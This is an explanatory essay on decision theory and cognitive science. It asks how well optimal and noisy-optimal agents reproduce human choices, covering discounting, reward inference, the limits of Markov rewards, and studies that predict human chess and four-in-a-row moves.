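# Can optimal agents model human behaviour, and what does bounded rationality add?

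## What does it mean to model a person as an optimal agent?

An optimal agent is an idealised decision-maker that always takes the action that best serves its goal. Economists use such agents to predict what consumers and firms will choose, psychologists use them as a standard for measuring human choices, and researchers in artificial intelligence try to build approximations of them. The theory of bounded rationality, which goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, starts from the objection that people have limited time, knowledge and computing power, and that these limits shape how they decide. How serious this objection is depends on what researchers use the optimal model to claim.

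### Decision processes and the Bellman equation

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function, which assigns a number to how good each situation or action is for the agent at the moment it occurs. "Markov" means that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so if last night's sleep affects today's exam, the state must include how the agent slept.

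A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, for each state. The agent discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state onwards. An optimal policy has the highest value among all possible policies, however much computation it requires.

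A student has a free evening and can play a game or study. Playing gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later. Studying gives 0 now and leads to an exam one step later, which gives 3. So playing is worth 1 and studying is worth $0 + \gamma \times 3$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, studying is worth 1.5, so she studies; with $\gamma = 0.3$, it is worth 0.9, so she plays. The switch happens at $\gamma = 1/3$. In this model, playing is not a mistake but the optimal choice for a student who gives tomorrow's exam so little weight tonight.

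For longer problems the same reasoning takes the form of an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman published in 1957:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The value of an action, $Q^*(s,a)$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted best value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The best achievable value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the value of the best action there. For the patient student, $Q^*$ is 1.5 for studying and 1 for playing.

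Choosing a best action in each state, one state at a time, yields the best policy overall, as Rawat (2026) proves in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Consider any other policy, including one that randomises or depends on the entire past. At its first step it cannot do better than the maximum in the brackets, because an average over actions never exceeds the best of them. The same holds at every later step. After $n$ steps, the remaining rewards carry a weight of $\gamma^n$, which shrinks towards zero, so no policy can achieve more than $V^*$. A policy that takes a maximising action in every state achieves exactly $V^*$ and is therefore optimal. Conversely, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states, as the "fundamental theorem" of finite decision processes, that a policy is optimal from every starting state only if it picks a maximising action in every state. The best action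 takes future rewards into account; an agent that went for the larger immediate reward would play every evening, whatever its discount factor.

The proof ignores the computation needed to find the maximum. Bellman calculated that solving a ten-stage problem by brute force, with ten possible settings at each stage, would take ten billion evaluations, or 2.77 million hours at one per second. His equation avoids this by solving the stages one at a time, but the number of states can also become unmanageably large. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1950 that an exhaustive search of chess would have to examine about $10^{120}$ positions. An optimal policy for chess exists mathematically, but nobody has found it. Bounded optimality, by contrast, ranks only the programs that a given machine can run.

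When an agent discounts by a constant factor, pushing a whole choice further into the future never changes which option it prefers, because each extra step of delay multiplies both options by the same $\gamma$. A student with $\gamma = 0.5$ who plans on Monday to study on Friday still wants to study when Friday comes. Choice experiments have repeatedly found behaviour that contradicts the standard models, and Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, lists the economist David Laibson's quasi-hyperbolic model among the responses. This model multiplies all delayed rewards by one extra factor. Suppose that factor is 0.6 and $\gamma$ is still 0.5. The day before, both rewards are in the future, so the factor applies to both and the student prefers studying by 0.45 to 0.3. On the evening itself, the factor applies only to studying, which is now worth $0.6 \times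 1.5 = 0.9$ against 1 for playing, so she plays even though she had planned to study.

### Adding errors

A patient optimal student studies every single evening. One evening off refutes the model, which is a harsh standard for a theory of people. The common repair is the noisy-optimal rule, also called Boltzmann or softmax choice, under which better actions are exponentially more likely but errors occur:

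$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

The parameter $\beta$, the inverse temperature, ranges from 0 (all actions equally likely) towards infinity (always the best action). With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, studying gets a weight of $e^{3} \approx 20.1$ and playing a weight of $e^{2} \approx 7.4$, so the student studies about 73% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the two values are nearly equal, and she studies about 45% of the time. Errors become rarer as the gap in value between the actions grows. If the exam reward were 10 instead of 3, the student with $\gamma = 0.5$ would skip studying about three times in ten thousand.

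*Limited or Biased* (2022), a study of simulated investors, describes this as the most common model of boundedly rational human choice. The modeller first solves the problem for a fully rational agent, then passes that agent's action values through the formula. The resulting "bounded" agent therefore knows the exact value of every action, calculated as if all its later choices will be optimal, and makes mistakes only when it acts.

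There are at least two ways to justify this formula over other models of noisy choice. One argument, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), assumes only that a person's expected reward falls short of the maximum by some fixed amount. Many probability distributions meet that condition, and the one with maximum entropy, which assumes nothing further about the person, has the exponential form above. The 73% student, for example, averages about 1.37, which is 0.13 below the best possible 1.5. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun instead start from an agent that is indifferent between its actions and has a limited amount of energy for finding out which are good. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the formula is the optimal policy for such an agent, with $\beta$ characterising the energy. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) likewise treats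 $\beta$ as the resources available for deliberation. So $\beta$ might measure a real limit on thinking or how little the modeller knows about the person, and fitting its value does not settle which.

The rule also gives too much weight to duplicate options. If the student gets a second game just as good as the first, the odds of studying against either game stay at 2.7 to 1, but the chance of studying drops from 73% to 58% because there are now two games. Adding a duplicate should hardly change how often a sensible person studies. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists the property behind this, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, among the rule's features, and points to random-utility models as another plausible account of noisy choice. In those models, the person always picks the option with the highest utility, but the utilities fluctuate at random.

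### An ideal agent can still be ignorant

An agent with unlimited computation may reason perfectly and still not know which world it is in. Its best policy then has to include finding out.

In a Bayes-adaptive decision problem, the agent starts with probabilities over the possible environments and updates them with each observation. Its state includes both the physical situation and everything it has observed so far. The Bellman equation still applies to this larger state, and the value it assigns to each action automatically includes the value of the information that action provides.

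Suppose an office worker's usual lunch place gives her a reward of 1 every day. A new place has opened that gives 3 every day with probability 0.2 and 0 every day otherwise, and one visit reveals which. The expected reward of that visit is 0.6, so the usual place is better if she considers only one meal. But with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, always eating at the usual place is worth 10, while trying the new one and then eating wherever is better is worth $0.2 \times 30 + 0.8 \times (0 + 0.9 \times 10) = 13.2$, so she should try it. With $\gamma = 0.3$, staying is worth 1.43 and trying the new place is worth 1.2, so she should stay, even though the new place might be much better.

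Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, make the same point with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed and must decide whether the neighbouring bush is worth the energy of the trip. If the caterpillar is impatient enough, it is right to stay put, and it never learns whether the bush was better. Its choice is rational given what it knows, even if it looks like a blunder to an observer who knows what is in the bush. Much of what looks irrational in people may also be rational given what they know.

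Even a perfect reasoner does worse when it lacks useful information. A worker who knew about the new place in advance would expect 14, while one who has to find out would expect 13.2. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the general reason for such gaps, which is that an agent without the information may need extra actions to gather it. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that optimal exploration reduces uncertainty only when doing so raises expected future reward, so an optimal agent would not explore to learn facts that could never change what it does.

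All this makes the computation much harder, because the agent must plan over every course its own learning might take. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, call exact solutions "notoriously taxing" and use approximations instead. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some probability to every computable environment, more to simpler ones, and maximises expected reward averaged over all of them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI is itself not computable.

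### Learning a policy from experience

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent improves its policy by acting and observing the rewards. It aims to solve the same Bellman equation but does not need to know the probabilities in advance. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate of every action value. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it just took part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value it currently estimates for the best next action.

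Suppose the patient student learns this way, with all estimates starting at 0 and each update going halfway to its target. After her first evening of study, the estimate for studying is still 0, because she doesn't yet know what an exam is worth. Sitting the exam raises the estimate for exams to 1.5. Over the next three rounds, the estimate for studying rises to 0.375, then 0.75, then 1.03, which is more than playing can ever offer. If she had started with an evening of play instead, the estimate for playing would have risen to 0.5 while the estimate for studying stayed at 0. She would then never have studied if she always took the action with the higher estimate.

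This is why the guarantee has conditions. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) shows that the estimates reach the optimal values in any finite decision process, provided the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and its adjustments shrink at a suitable rate. The guarantee also requires a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Once the learner has to generalise between similar states, as any learner in a large world must, there is no global guarantee. Rawat describes cases in which the estimates grow without bound, and warns that these methods can settle on a poor policy with no sign of a problem.

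Experience may well bring a person close to the optimum in choices they make often, such as what to eat for breakfast or which route to take to work, and the theorem gives some reason to expect this. It gives no reason to expect the same of rare decisions, such as choosing a career, because it assumes that each choice is repeated infinitely often. The algorithms in their present form are also not good models of how humans learn. They typically start with no knowledge and need millions of trials, whereas animals have innate expectations and some grasp of the physical world, and learn far faster.

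### What would count as reproducing behaviour?

People who argue about whether optimal agents can reproduce what humans do often have different achievements in mind. There are at least three.

- **Matching average choices.** The model gets right what people mostly do, or how often they do it.
- **Matching errors and response times.** The model also gets right which mistakes people make, when, and how long they take to decide.
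- **Predicting behaviour in new situations.** The modeller fits the model in one setting and it holds up in another, with different rewards or different options.

Suppose an observer records that a student studies on 73 evenings out of 100. A strictly optimal model with $\gamma = 0.5$ is right about those 73 evenings and wrong about the other 27. The noisy-optimal rule with $\beta = 2$ matches the frequency exactly. However, it doesn't predict response times, because its formula doesn't include time, and it treats the 27 evenings of play as random slips, though they may all have been Fridays.

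Even the perfect match on frequency is weaker evidence than it looks, because a student with $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\beta = 1.25$ would also study 73% of the time. She cares more about the future, but her choices respond less to any given difference in value. Observing more evenings like these could never distinguish the two models. If the exam's reward drops from 3 to 1, however, the model with $\gamma = 0.5$ predicts 27% studying, while the one with $\gamma = 0.6$ predicts 38%. For most purposes, predicting behaviour in new situations is the most important of the three tests, and it is also the hardest to pass by adjusting parameters.

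### The "as if" defence

Economists have long known that people do not solve Bellman equations in their heads. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage gave the classic reply to this objection in 1948, when writing about expected utility theory, in which people choose the gamble with the highest probability-weighted utility. In a passage quoted by Moscati, they claim only that individuals "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility", so it does not matter whether anyone really does the calculation. They gave the example of an expert billiard player, whose shots an observer could predict well by assuming that he knows the mathematics of colliding balls. The player does not know the mathematics, but he would not be an expert if his shots did not roughly match it.

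Friedman extended the argument to firms in 1953. Businesses that happen to act as profit-maximisers prosper and grow while the others lose resources, so the survivors look like maximisers regardless of how their managers make decisions.

The defence claims less than its critics sometimes suppose. It makes no claim about mental processes, and it allows for models that work only in some circumstances. Friedman compared the model to the formula for bodies falling in a vacuum, which works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. He counted the specification of where a formula works as part of the hypothesis. Success with one kind of phenomenon also lends only limited support for another. For example, predicting purchases well does not show that a model will predict response times well.

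I think most critics would grant that the defence is sound within those limits, but both examples depend on bad choices having already been eliminated, through years of practice for the billiard player and bankruptcy for the firm. A beginner at billiards does not play as if he knew the mathematics. When no such process exists, as with a decision someone makes once in a lifetime, the argument gives no reason to expect optimal behaviour, and only the model's predictions can justify using it.

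Many behavioural economists hold that a theory should identify the processes that produce behaviour as well as predict choices, and they present their own models as doing so. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-if behavioral economics*, reply that these are still "as if" models, which mostly add parameters to the old ones to fit the data better. Moscati goes further and counts the simple rules of thumb favoured by Gigerenzer's school as "as if" models, because they too require more mental work than real people could do. He does not consider this a defect.

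The dispute matters in practice when the conditions of thinking change, such as when people have half as long to decide. An optimal model that leaves out the time and effort of thinking predicts the same choices as before, while a model of the process can predict which choices will get worse. Optimal models also need a reward function. An engineer writes it down in advance, but an economist has to infer it from the same choices that the model is supposed to explain. If some reward function can be found to fit any behaviour, a good fit is little evidence for the model.

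## Is there always some goal that makes behaviour optimal?

Every deterministic policy, meaning one that picks a single action in each state, is optimal for some reward function. One such function gives a reward of 1 whenever the person does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Following the policy then earns 1 at every step, for a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the maximum possible. Rewards like this can make a student who plays every evening optimal, or a man who bangs his head against a wall every morning. A reward of zero for everything also works, since it makes all policies optimal.

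Policies that randomise are harder to fit. If studying is worth 1.5 and playing is worth 1, the student gains by shifting probability from playing to studying. Randomising is therefore optimal only if the agent is indifferent between the actions she mixes. A reward that makes studying and playing equally valuable would fit a student who studies on 73% of evenings, but it would fit one who studies on 10% or 99% just as well.

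Suppose an observer has watched a student for 100 evenings and wants to predict what she will do on the next. One reward function assigns reward to everything she has done so far and to studying on evening 101. Another assigns reward to the same past behaviour and to playing on evening 101. Both fit the record perfectly, so the claim that people are optimal for some reward function predicts nothing until the modeller limits which reward functions are allowed. The same is true of models that add penalties for mental effort, if the modeller can choose the penalties freely.

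### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

So far the person has been a perfect optimiser. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption and ask what behaviour reveals about a person who may plan badly. They suppose that an observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy, and so can already predict everything she will do. The observer's remaining task is to split the policy $\pi$ into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. A pair fits if $p(R) = \pi$.

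Take a student who studies every evening. At least three pairs fit her:

- She likes games a little and good exam results a lot, and her planner picks the policy with the highest total reward.
- She dislikes games a little and good exam results a lot, so every reward has the opposite sign, and her planner picks the policy with the lowest total reward.
- She doesn't care about anything, and her planner returns "study" whatever reward function it receives.

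For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. This general theorem follows from the third kind of planner, which ignores the reward and always returns the same policy. So without assumptions about how well a person plans, her behaviour is consistent with her wanting anything. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that facts about what is the case don't imply what ought to be.

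Researchers who infer goals from behaviour already knew of two milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward changes neither the person's choices nor which outcomes they prefer, so this ambiguity is harmless. Different reward functions can also make the same actions optimal in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in enough other environments. This remedy fails when the planner is unknown, because the behaviour in each new environment can be split into a planner and a reward function in just as many ways.

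### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists often face similar problems. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists pick a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that picking a simple explanation doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object.

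1. Take the simplest pair that fits the person. Running its planner on its reward function outputs her policy, so a few extra instructions turn a program for the pair into a program for the policy. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair.
2. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. One such pair combines a planner that always returns the policy with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for obeying the policy. A third is the second with both signs flipped.
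3. All three are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair, whoever the person is.
4. Flipping both signs in the reasonable pair, the one that people would accept as a fair account of her goals and failings, also takes only a few instructions. So simplicity barely distinguishes her goals from their exact opposite.

The figure of "a few instructions" depends on the programming language. A language could be designed to express the reasonable pair in a single character and everything else at enormous length. The proof therefore assumes a language that expresses basic operations, such as flipping a sign, in short programs. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a program ten bits shorter than another is about a thousand times as likely. But switching to another ordinary language can change program lengths by more than ten bits, so it would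 be unwise to base a conclusion about what someone wants on a gap of that size.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They point out that a reasonable pair must specify how biased people are in every situation. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so any pair contains information about whoever is judging what is rational.

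This part of the argument is weaker. It shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and a person's real goals and limitations might be the shortest way to generate it. The laws of physics and the initial state of the universe also contain more information than the observations they explain, yet few people give up on simplicity in physics for that reason. Calculation can't settle the matter, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. But even if the conjecture is false, the pair with flipped signs is still about as simple as the reasonable one.

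We need something other than simplicity to choose between these explanations. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Even the weak assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the explanation that the student hates good results but always ends up with them.

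Evidence other than behaviour could also help. If a scan showed that the student's brain weighs up imagined exam results before she opens a book, this would count against a planner that ignores rewards. But someone would still have to decide which brain activity represents a goal. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether a complete model of the brain would solve the problem. Byrnes guessed that it would, but only with a rule for inferring beliefs, preferences and biases from the model. Such a rule is another assumption, though a less arbitrary one if it also agrees with what people say about themselves.

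All the pairs that fit a complete policy make the same predictions, so the ambiguity doesn't prevent anyone from predicting behaviour. It does affect claims that someone has made a mistake, because an evening of play is a lapse under one pair and a complete success under another. This matters a great deal to anyone who infers people's goals to help them.

### Goals that no reward can express

Some goals cannot be expressed by any reward function, even though it is easy to find a reward function that makes a single policy optimal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three kinds of task that demand more than this. One is a set of acceptable policies, which should all be equally good and better than every other policy. Another is a ranking of policies, and the third is a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For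 each kind, they prove that there are tasks no reward function can capture if the reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state.

Their simplest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Suppose someone eats fish or pasta at lunch and at dinner, and wants fish exactly once a day. The acceptable policies are fish then pasta, and pasta then fish. If both are optimal, the Bellman equation implies that fish and pasta are equally good choices at each meal, so eating fish twice or pasta twice is also optimal. Therefore, no reward for individual dishes at individual meals can make only the two acceptable policies optimal.

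The same problem arises when an agent on a grid must keep moving in one direction of its choice. Any reward that makes all four directions optimal also makes zigzagging optimal. The problem also occurs in examples that weren't constructed to cause it. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition they tried, there were some sets that rewards couldn't express. The share that rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

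Relaxing the standard helps in some cases. If the diner only wants to avoid having fish twice, three of the four policies are acceptable. No reward makes exactly those three equally good, but a small penalty on fish at each meal makes all three better than fish twice. However, the diner then prefers having no fish at all, which was never part of her goal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for when a reward can express three other types of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what could have happened as well as on what did.

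Many human goals are about patterns, such as having a varied diet, keeping a promise or treating two children equally. The modeller can express them by including more of the past in the state. If the state at dinner includes what the diner had for lunch, a reward of 1 for choosing the other dish expresses the goal of a varied diet. But if the state contains the entire past, every deterministic pattern of behaviour is again optimal for some reward. The modeller therefore has to decide which parts of the past a person can care about before the assumption of optimality can rule out any deterministic behaviour.

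The claim that behaviour is optimal is also more substantive if the same reward function has to work in different environments. Abel and colleagues show that a reward function can exist for a task in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses the task in all of them.

### A goal that behaviour can refute

Suppose a person cares only about amounts of money and the dates on which she receives them, and discounts by a constant factor $\gamma$ per day. She takes 100 today over 110 tomorrow, so

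$$100 > 110\gamma, \quad \text{which means} \quad \gamma < 0.909.$$

She also prefers 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days, so

$$110\gamma^{31} > 100\gamma^{30}, \quad \text{which means} \quad \gamma > 0.909.$$

No value of $\gamma$ satisfies both, even if the second hundred is worth less to her than the first. If she valued 110 only 5% more than 100, for example, the threshold would move to about 0.952 for both choices. An optimal agent with this goal and constant discounting cannot make this pair of choices, so the model can be wrong.

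A modeller can still treat the behaviour as optimal by adding to the goal. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that someone may care about what happens on a particular date, such as having wine on one day and not on another, without ever disagreeing with her future self about it. Similarly, the person may need 100 today for the train home. This is a good explanation, but it also implies that she should wait for the 110 if she already has a train ticket.

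People often confuse the pair of choices in the example with a later change of mind. The person makes both choices on the same day, which doesn't show whether she would change her mind when day 30 arrives. David Laibson's model, with its extra factor on all delayed rewards, allows both choices and also predicts that she will take the 100 on day 30. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, observed that many experiments had found people more sensitive to an early delay than to a late one, but that all the experiments he knew of had been done at a single point in time. Researchers had mostly assumed that people who chose this way would later change their minds.

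### Can doubt about the payment explain it?

Promised money doesn't always arrive. If the offer has a known, constant risk $\lambda$ per day of falling through, the chance that it survives $D$ days is $e^{-\lambda D}$, which is ordinary constant discounting. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers someone who doesn't know the risk. If she spreads her belief over possible values of $\lambda$ according to an exponential distribution with mean $k$, the chance of being paid is

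$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\, e^{-\lambda/k}\, e^{-\lambda D}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+kD}.$$

This function, known as hyperbolic discounting, falls steeply at first and then flattens out. It flattens because an offer that has lasted a month is probably one of the safe ones, so the 31st day adds little risk.

With $k = 0.12$, the promise of 110 tomorrow is worth $110/1.12 = 98.2$, so she takes the 100 today. The promise of 100 in 30 days is worth 21.7 and that of 110 in 31 days is worth 23.3, so she prefers the 110. Both choices maximise expected money, and she places no extra value on getting money sooner for its own sake.

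Halevy proves more generally that a person who never intends to deviate from her plans shows falling impatience exactly when the risk of losing the reward, given that it hasn't been lost yet, declines over time. The risk of death alone therefore doesn't easily explain falling impatience, because after childhood that risk rises with age. It could do so only if people learned enough about their own robustness from surviving to offset the effect of ageing.

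Sozou's explanation requires too much doubt. To take 100 today over 110 tomorrow, the person must have a $k$ above 0.1, which means believing that a payment due in 30 days has less than a 25% chance of arriving. In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007) asked students in Tokyo to choose between immediate and delayed sums of hypothetical money, and then to estimate their chances of getting the delayed money. The estimates fell hyperbolically, as Sozou had assumed, but the median rate was only 0.0014 per day, about seventy times too small to produce the choice. At that rate, a payment due in 30 days has a 96% chance of arriving, and 110 tomorrow is worth 109.8 today.

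This comparison is limited because none of these students discounted steeply enough to take the 100, and people who do take it may have more serious doubts. The students' answers also raise another problem for the theory. They put the chance of receiving money after a year at about 60%, but their median discount rate implies that they valued it at about 85% of immediate money. If delayed money were worth its expected value, as Sozou assumes, the two percentages would be the same. Students whose confidence fell faster did tend to discount more, with a rank correlation of 0.47, so doubt probably plays some part. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that doubt doesn't fully explain discounting and that simple dislike of waiting may be involved, though a sample of about 30 students is too small to show how much each contributes.

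The theory also fails to explain an actual change of mind. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) gives the example of someone who decides in February to do seven hours of tax work on 1 April instead of eight hours on 15 April, then puts it off when April comes. With unknown risk, the theory predicts the opposite, because an obligation or offer that has survived until now looks more likely to last. In the money example, if the offer still stands after 30 days, the chance that it survives one more day is 97.5%. Waiting for the 110 is then worth 107.2, so the person sticks to her plan.

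Dasgupta and Maskin propose a different kind of uncertainty, in which rewards may arrive early. Suppose a blackbird can wait for raspberries worth 100, due on day 10, or blackberries worth 125, due on day 20. Each day there is a constant 5% risk that crows eat the fruit. As seen from the start, each fruit also has a 4% chance of ripening on any given day before it is due. The blackberries initially have an expected value of 72, against 68 for the raspberries, so the bird waits for the blackberries. If neither fruit ripens before day 10, much of the chance of early blackberries has passed. Their expected value is then 91, against 100 for the raspberries, so the bird does best to switch.

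So even a change of mind can be optimal. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals and people urges that work well in typical situations like this one but cause mistakes when the timing is unusual. A payment with a fixed date, such as 110 on day 31, is one of these unusual cases. The chance of early arrival can explain the urge, but it doesn't make it right to give in to it when the date is certain.

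Later experiments suggest that the two phenomena often occur separately. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, measured both in the same people and found that at least half stuck to their earlier choices. A quarter of those people still treated near and distant delays differently, as Sozou's theory allows. About half of the people who changed their minds had treated near and distant delays alike when asked on a single day, so a special preference for the present is not the obvious explanation for their reversals.

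People may also change their minds because they have learned something. A student who planned to study on Friday may find out that afternoon that an old friend is in town. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky show that when new information can arrive between two choices, the commonly observed reversals don't prove that anyone's preferences are inconsistent. Under the paper's assumptions about preferences, proof would require people to reverse their earlier ranking every time, and such data are rare.

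The strongest evidence against explaining the hyperbolic pattern by risk comes from tasks without any delay. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) gave people problems that required much the same calculation as valuing delayed money, but with no wait for payment. The hyperbolic pattern appeared almost unchanged. It was stronger in people whose choices were inconsistent or who were unsure of their answers, and it grew when the experimenters made the problems more complex. Neither impatience nor doubt about future payments can produce the pattern when nobody has to wait. Both may still affect choices about delayed payments, but much of the pattern seems to come from the difficulty of the calculation. The experimenters had also fixed what each option was worth, so no hidden goal could make the wrong answers optimal.

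## Do people act optimally when the goal is known?

The rules of a game or a paid laboratory task define success, so an observer doesn't have to infer the goal from behaviour. A chess player who leaves her queen where her opponent can take it for nothing has almost certainly made a mistake. She may be bored or want to finish quickly, but unusual rewards are a much less plausible explanation here than in a choice between receiving 100 today and 110 tomorrow.

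Such tasks also show what kind of errors people make. Under the noisy-optimal rule, errors are random, so the best action is always the most common one. If errors are systematic, most people will choose the same wrong action in some situations.

### Predicting chess moves

The best chess engines play far better than any person, so their moves are a reasonable substitute for the unknown optimal policy. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) measured how often an engine picks the move that a person made. They used games from the online platform Lichess to build nine test sets of about 500,000 positions each, one for each skill level between ratings of 1100 and 1900. The average rating on the site was 1525.

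Stockfish, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations, matched between 33% and 41% of human players' moves. Leela, which learned by playing against itself, matched 46% at best. Maia, a set of nine neural networks based on Leela's design, learned from human games instead, with one network for each skill level. Maia matched up to 53%, and each network did best on players close to the level it had learned from.

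Websites often weaken a chess engine by limiting how far it can look ahead, but engines evidently get worse at chess in a different way from people. Stockfish matched at most 35% of human players' moves when it looked five half-moves ahead and 41% when it looked fifteen ahead. The stronger versions were better at predicting players of almost every level, including weak ones. One version of Leela, another engine, matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

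On its own, the Stockfish result is what the noisy-optimal rule predicts. Under that rule the best move is always the most likely one, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the strongest engine should give the best single guess for beginners and masters alike, and no model could predict people better than a perfect engine. Maia predicts human moves better than much stronger engines do, which suggests that in many positions people tend to agree on a move that the engine wouldn't choose.

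Some of these moves may not be mistakes. Many positions have several equally good moves, and Maia may have learned which of them people prefer. Such preferences would depart from the noisy-optimal rule, which makes equally good moves equally likely. But they can't explain Maia's whole lead over Leela, which was about the same in positions where the second-best move was much worse than the best. Maia was also better at predicting large mistakes, though this is easy to achieve because an engine that looks for the best move will rarely propose a terrible one. When the researchers let Maia search ahead, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

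Newer models predict people's moves better. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one, trained on 169 million games. Allie, the system in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), also uses all the earlier moves in the game. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested the latest model, Maia-3, on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. Maia-3 matched 57.1% of moves, against 55.9% for Allie, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. Its advantage over the earlier models was larger for stronger players. The test didn't include Stockfish or Leela, and the engine figures from 2020 come from different positions, so they can't be compared directly with Maia-3's 57.1%.

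Maia-3 also became substantially more accurate when it was given the seven previous positions as well as the current one. People's moves seem to depend on how the position arose, even though the best move against a perfect opponent doesn't, apart from a few details such as the right to castle. Monroe and colleagues point out that players form plans, which their earlier moves reveal.

Even Maia-3 fails to predict the remaining 43% of moves. Some of these must be unpredictable, because the same person may play differently in the same position on different days, but the accuracy figures don't show how many. For a simpler game, four-in-a-row, *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* uses neural networks to estimate how well any model could predict people's moves.

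### Looking ahead in four-in-a-row

Predicting a move doesn't explain how the player found it, and chess is so complex that researchers have struggled to model the thinking of individual players. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game, four-in-a-row, to study how planning changes with practice. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ unfinished positions, so players still benefit from thinking several moves ahead.

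The model of a player scores a position by counting features, such as pieces that already form part of a line, and giving each feature a weight. It then explores possible continuations, always extending the sequence of moves that currently looks best for both sides, and discards moves that score badly. The model makes errors because its scores contain random noise and because, before every move, it leaves out some of the features on the board, as if the player had failed to notice them.

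The researchers could not directly observe how far ahead people looked, so they estimated it with a model. For each person, they looked for the model weights, noise, rate of oversights and amount of search that best predicted the person's moves. They then ran the model with these settings and used the length of the line of play it scored highest as their estimate of planning depth.

In games between 40 participants, the model predicted 40.8% of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it. It did better than an "oracle" that always makes an objectively correct move and chooses at random when several are correct. It also had some success on two harder tests. Its predicted response times had an average correlation of 0.35 with the real ones. When people chose between two moves in unfamiliar positions, which the researchers had selected to be difficult, it predicted 58.6% of the choices,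 compared with 50% for guessing.

Thirty other people played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in total. Their playing strength rose by 90 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 63% against their former selves. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of these points and fewer oversights for 46. The weights that people gave to the features became slightly worse, which lowered their rating by about 7 points, and the rest of the gain is unexplained. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, planning depth also rose and oversights fell with practice. Their weights improved too, but they had started with worse ones than the people in the laboratory.

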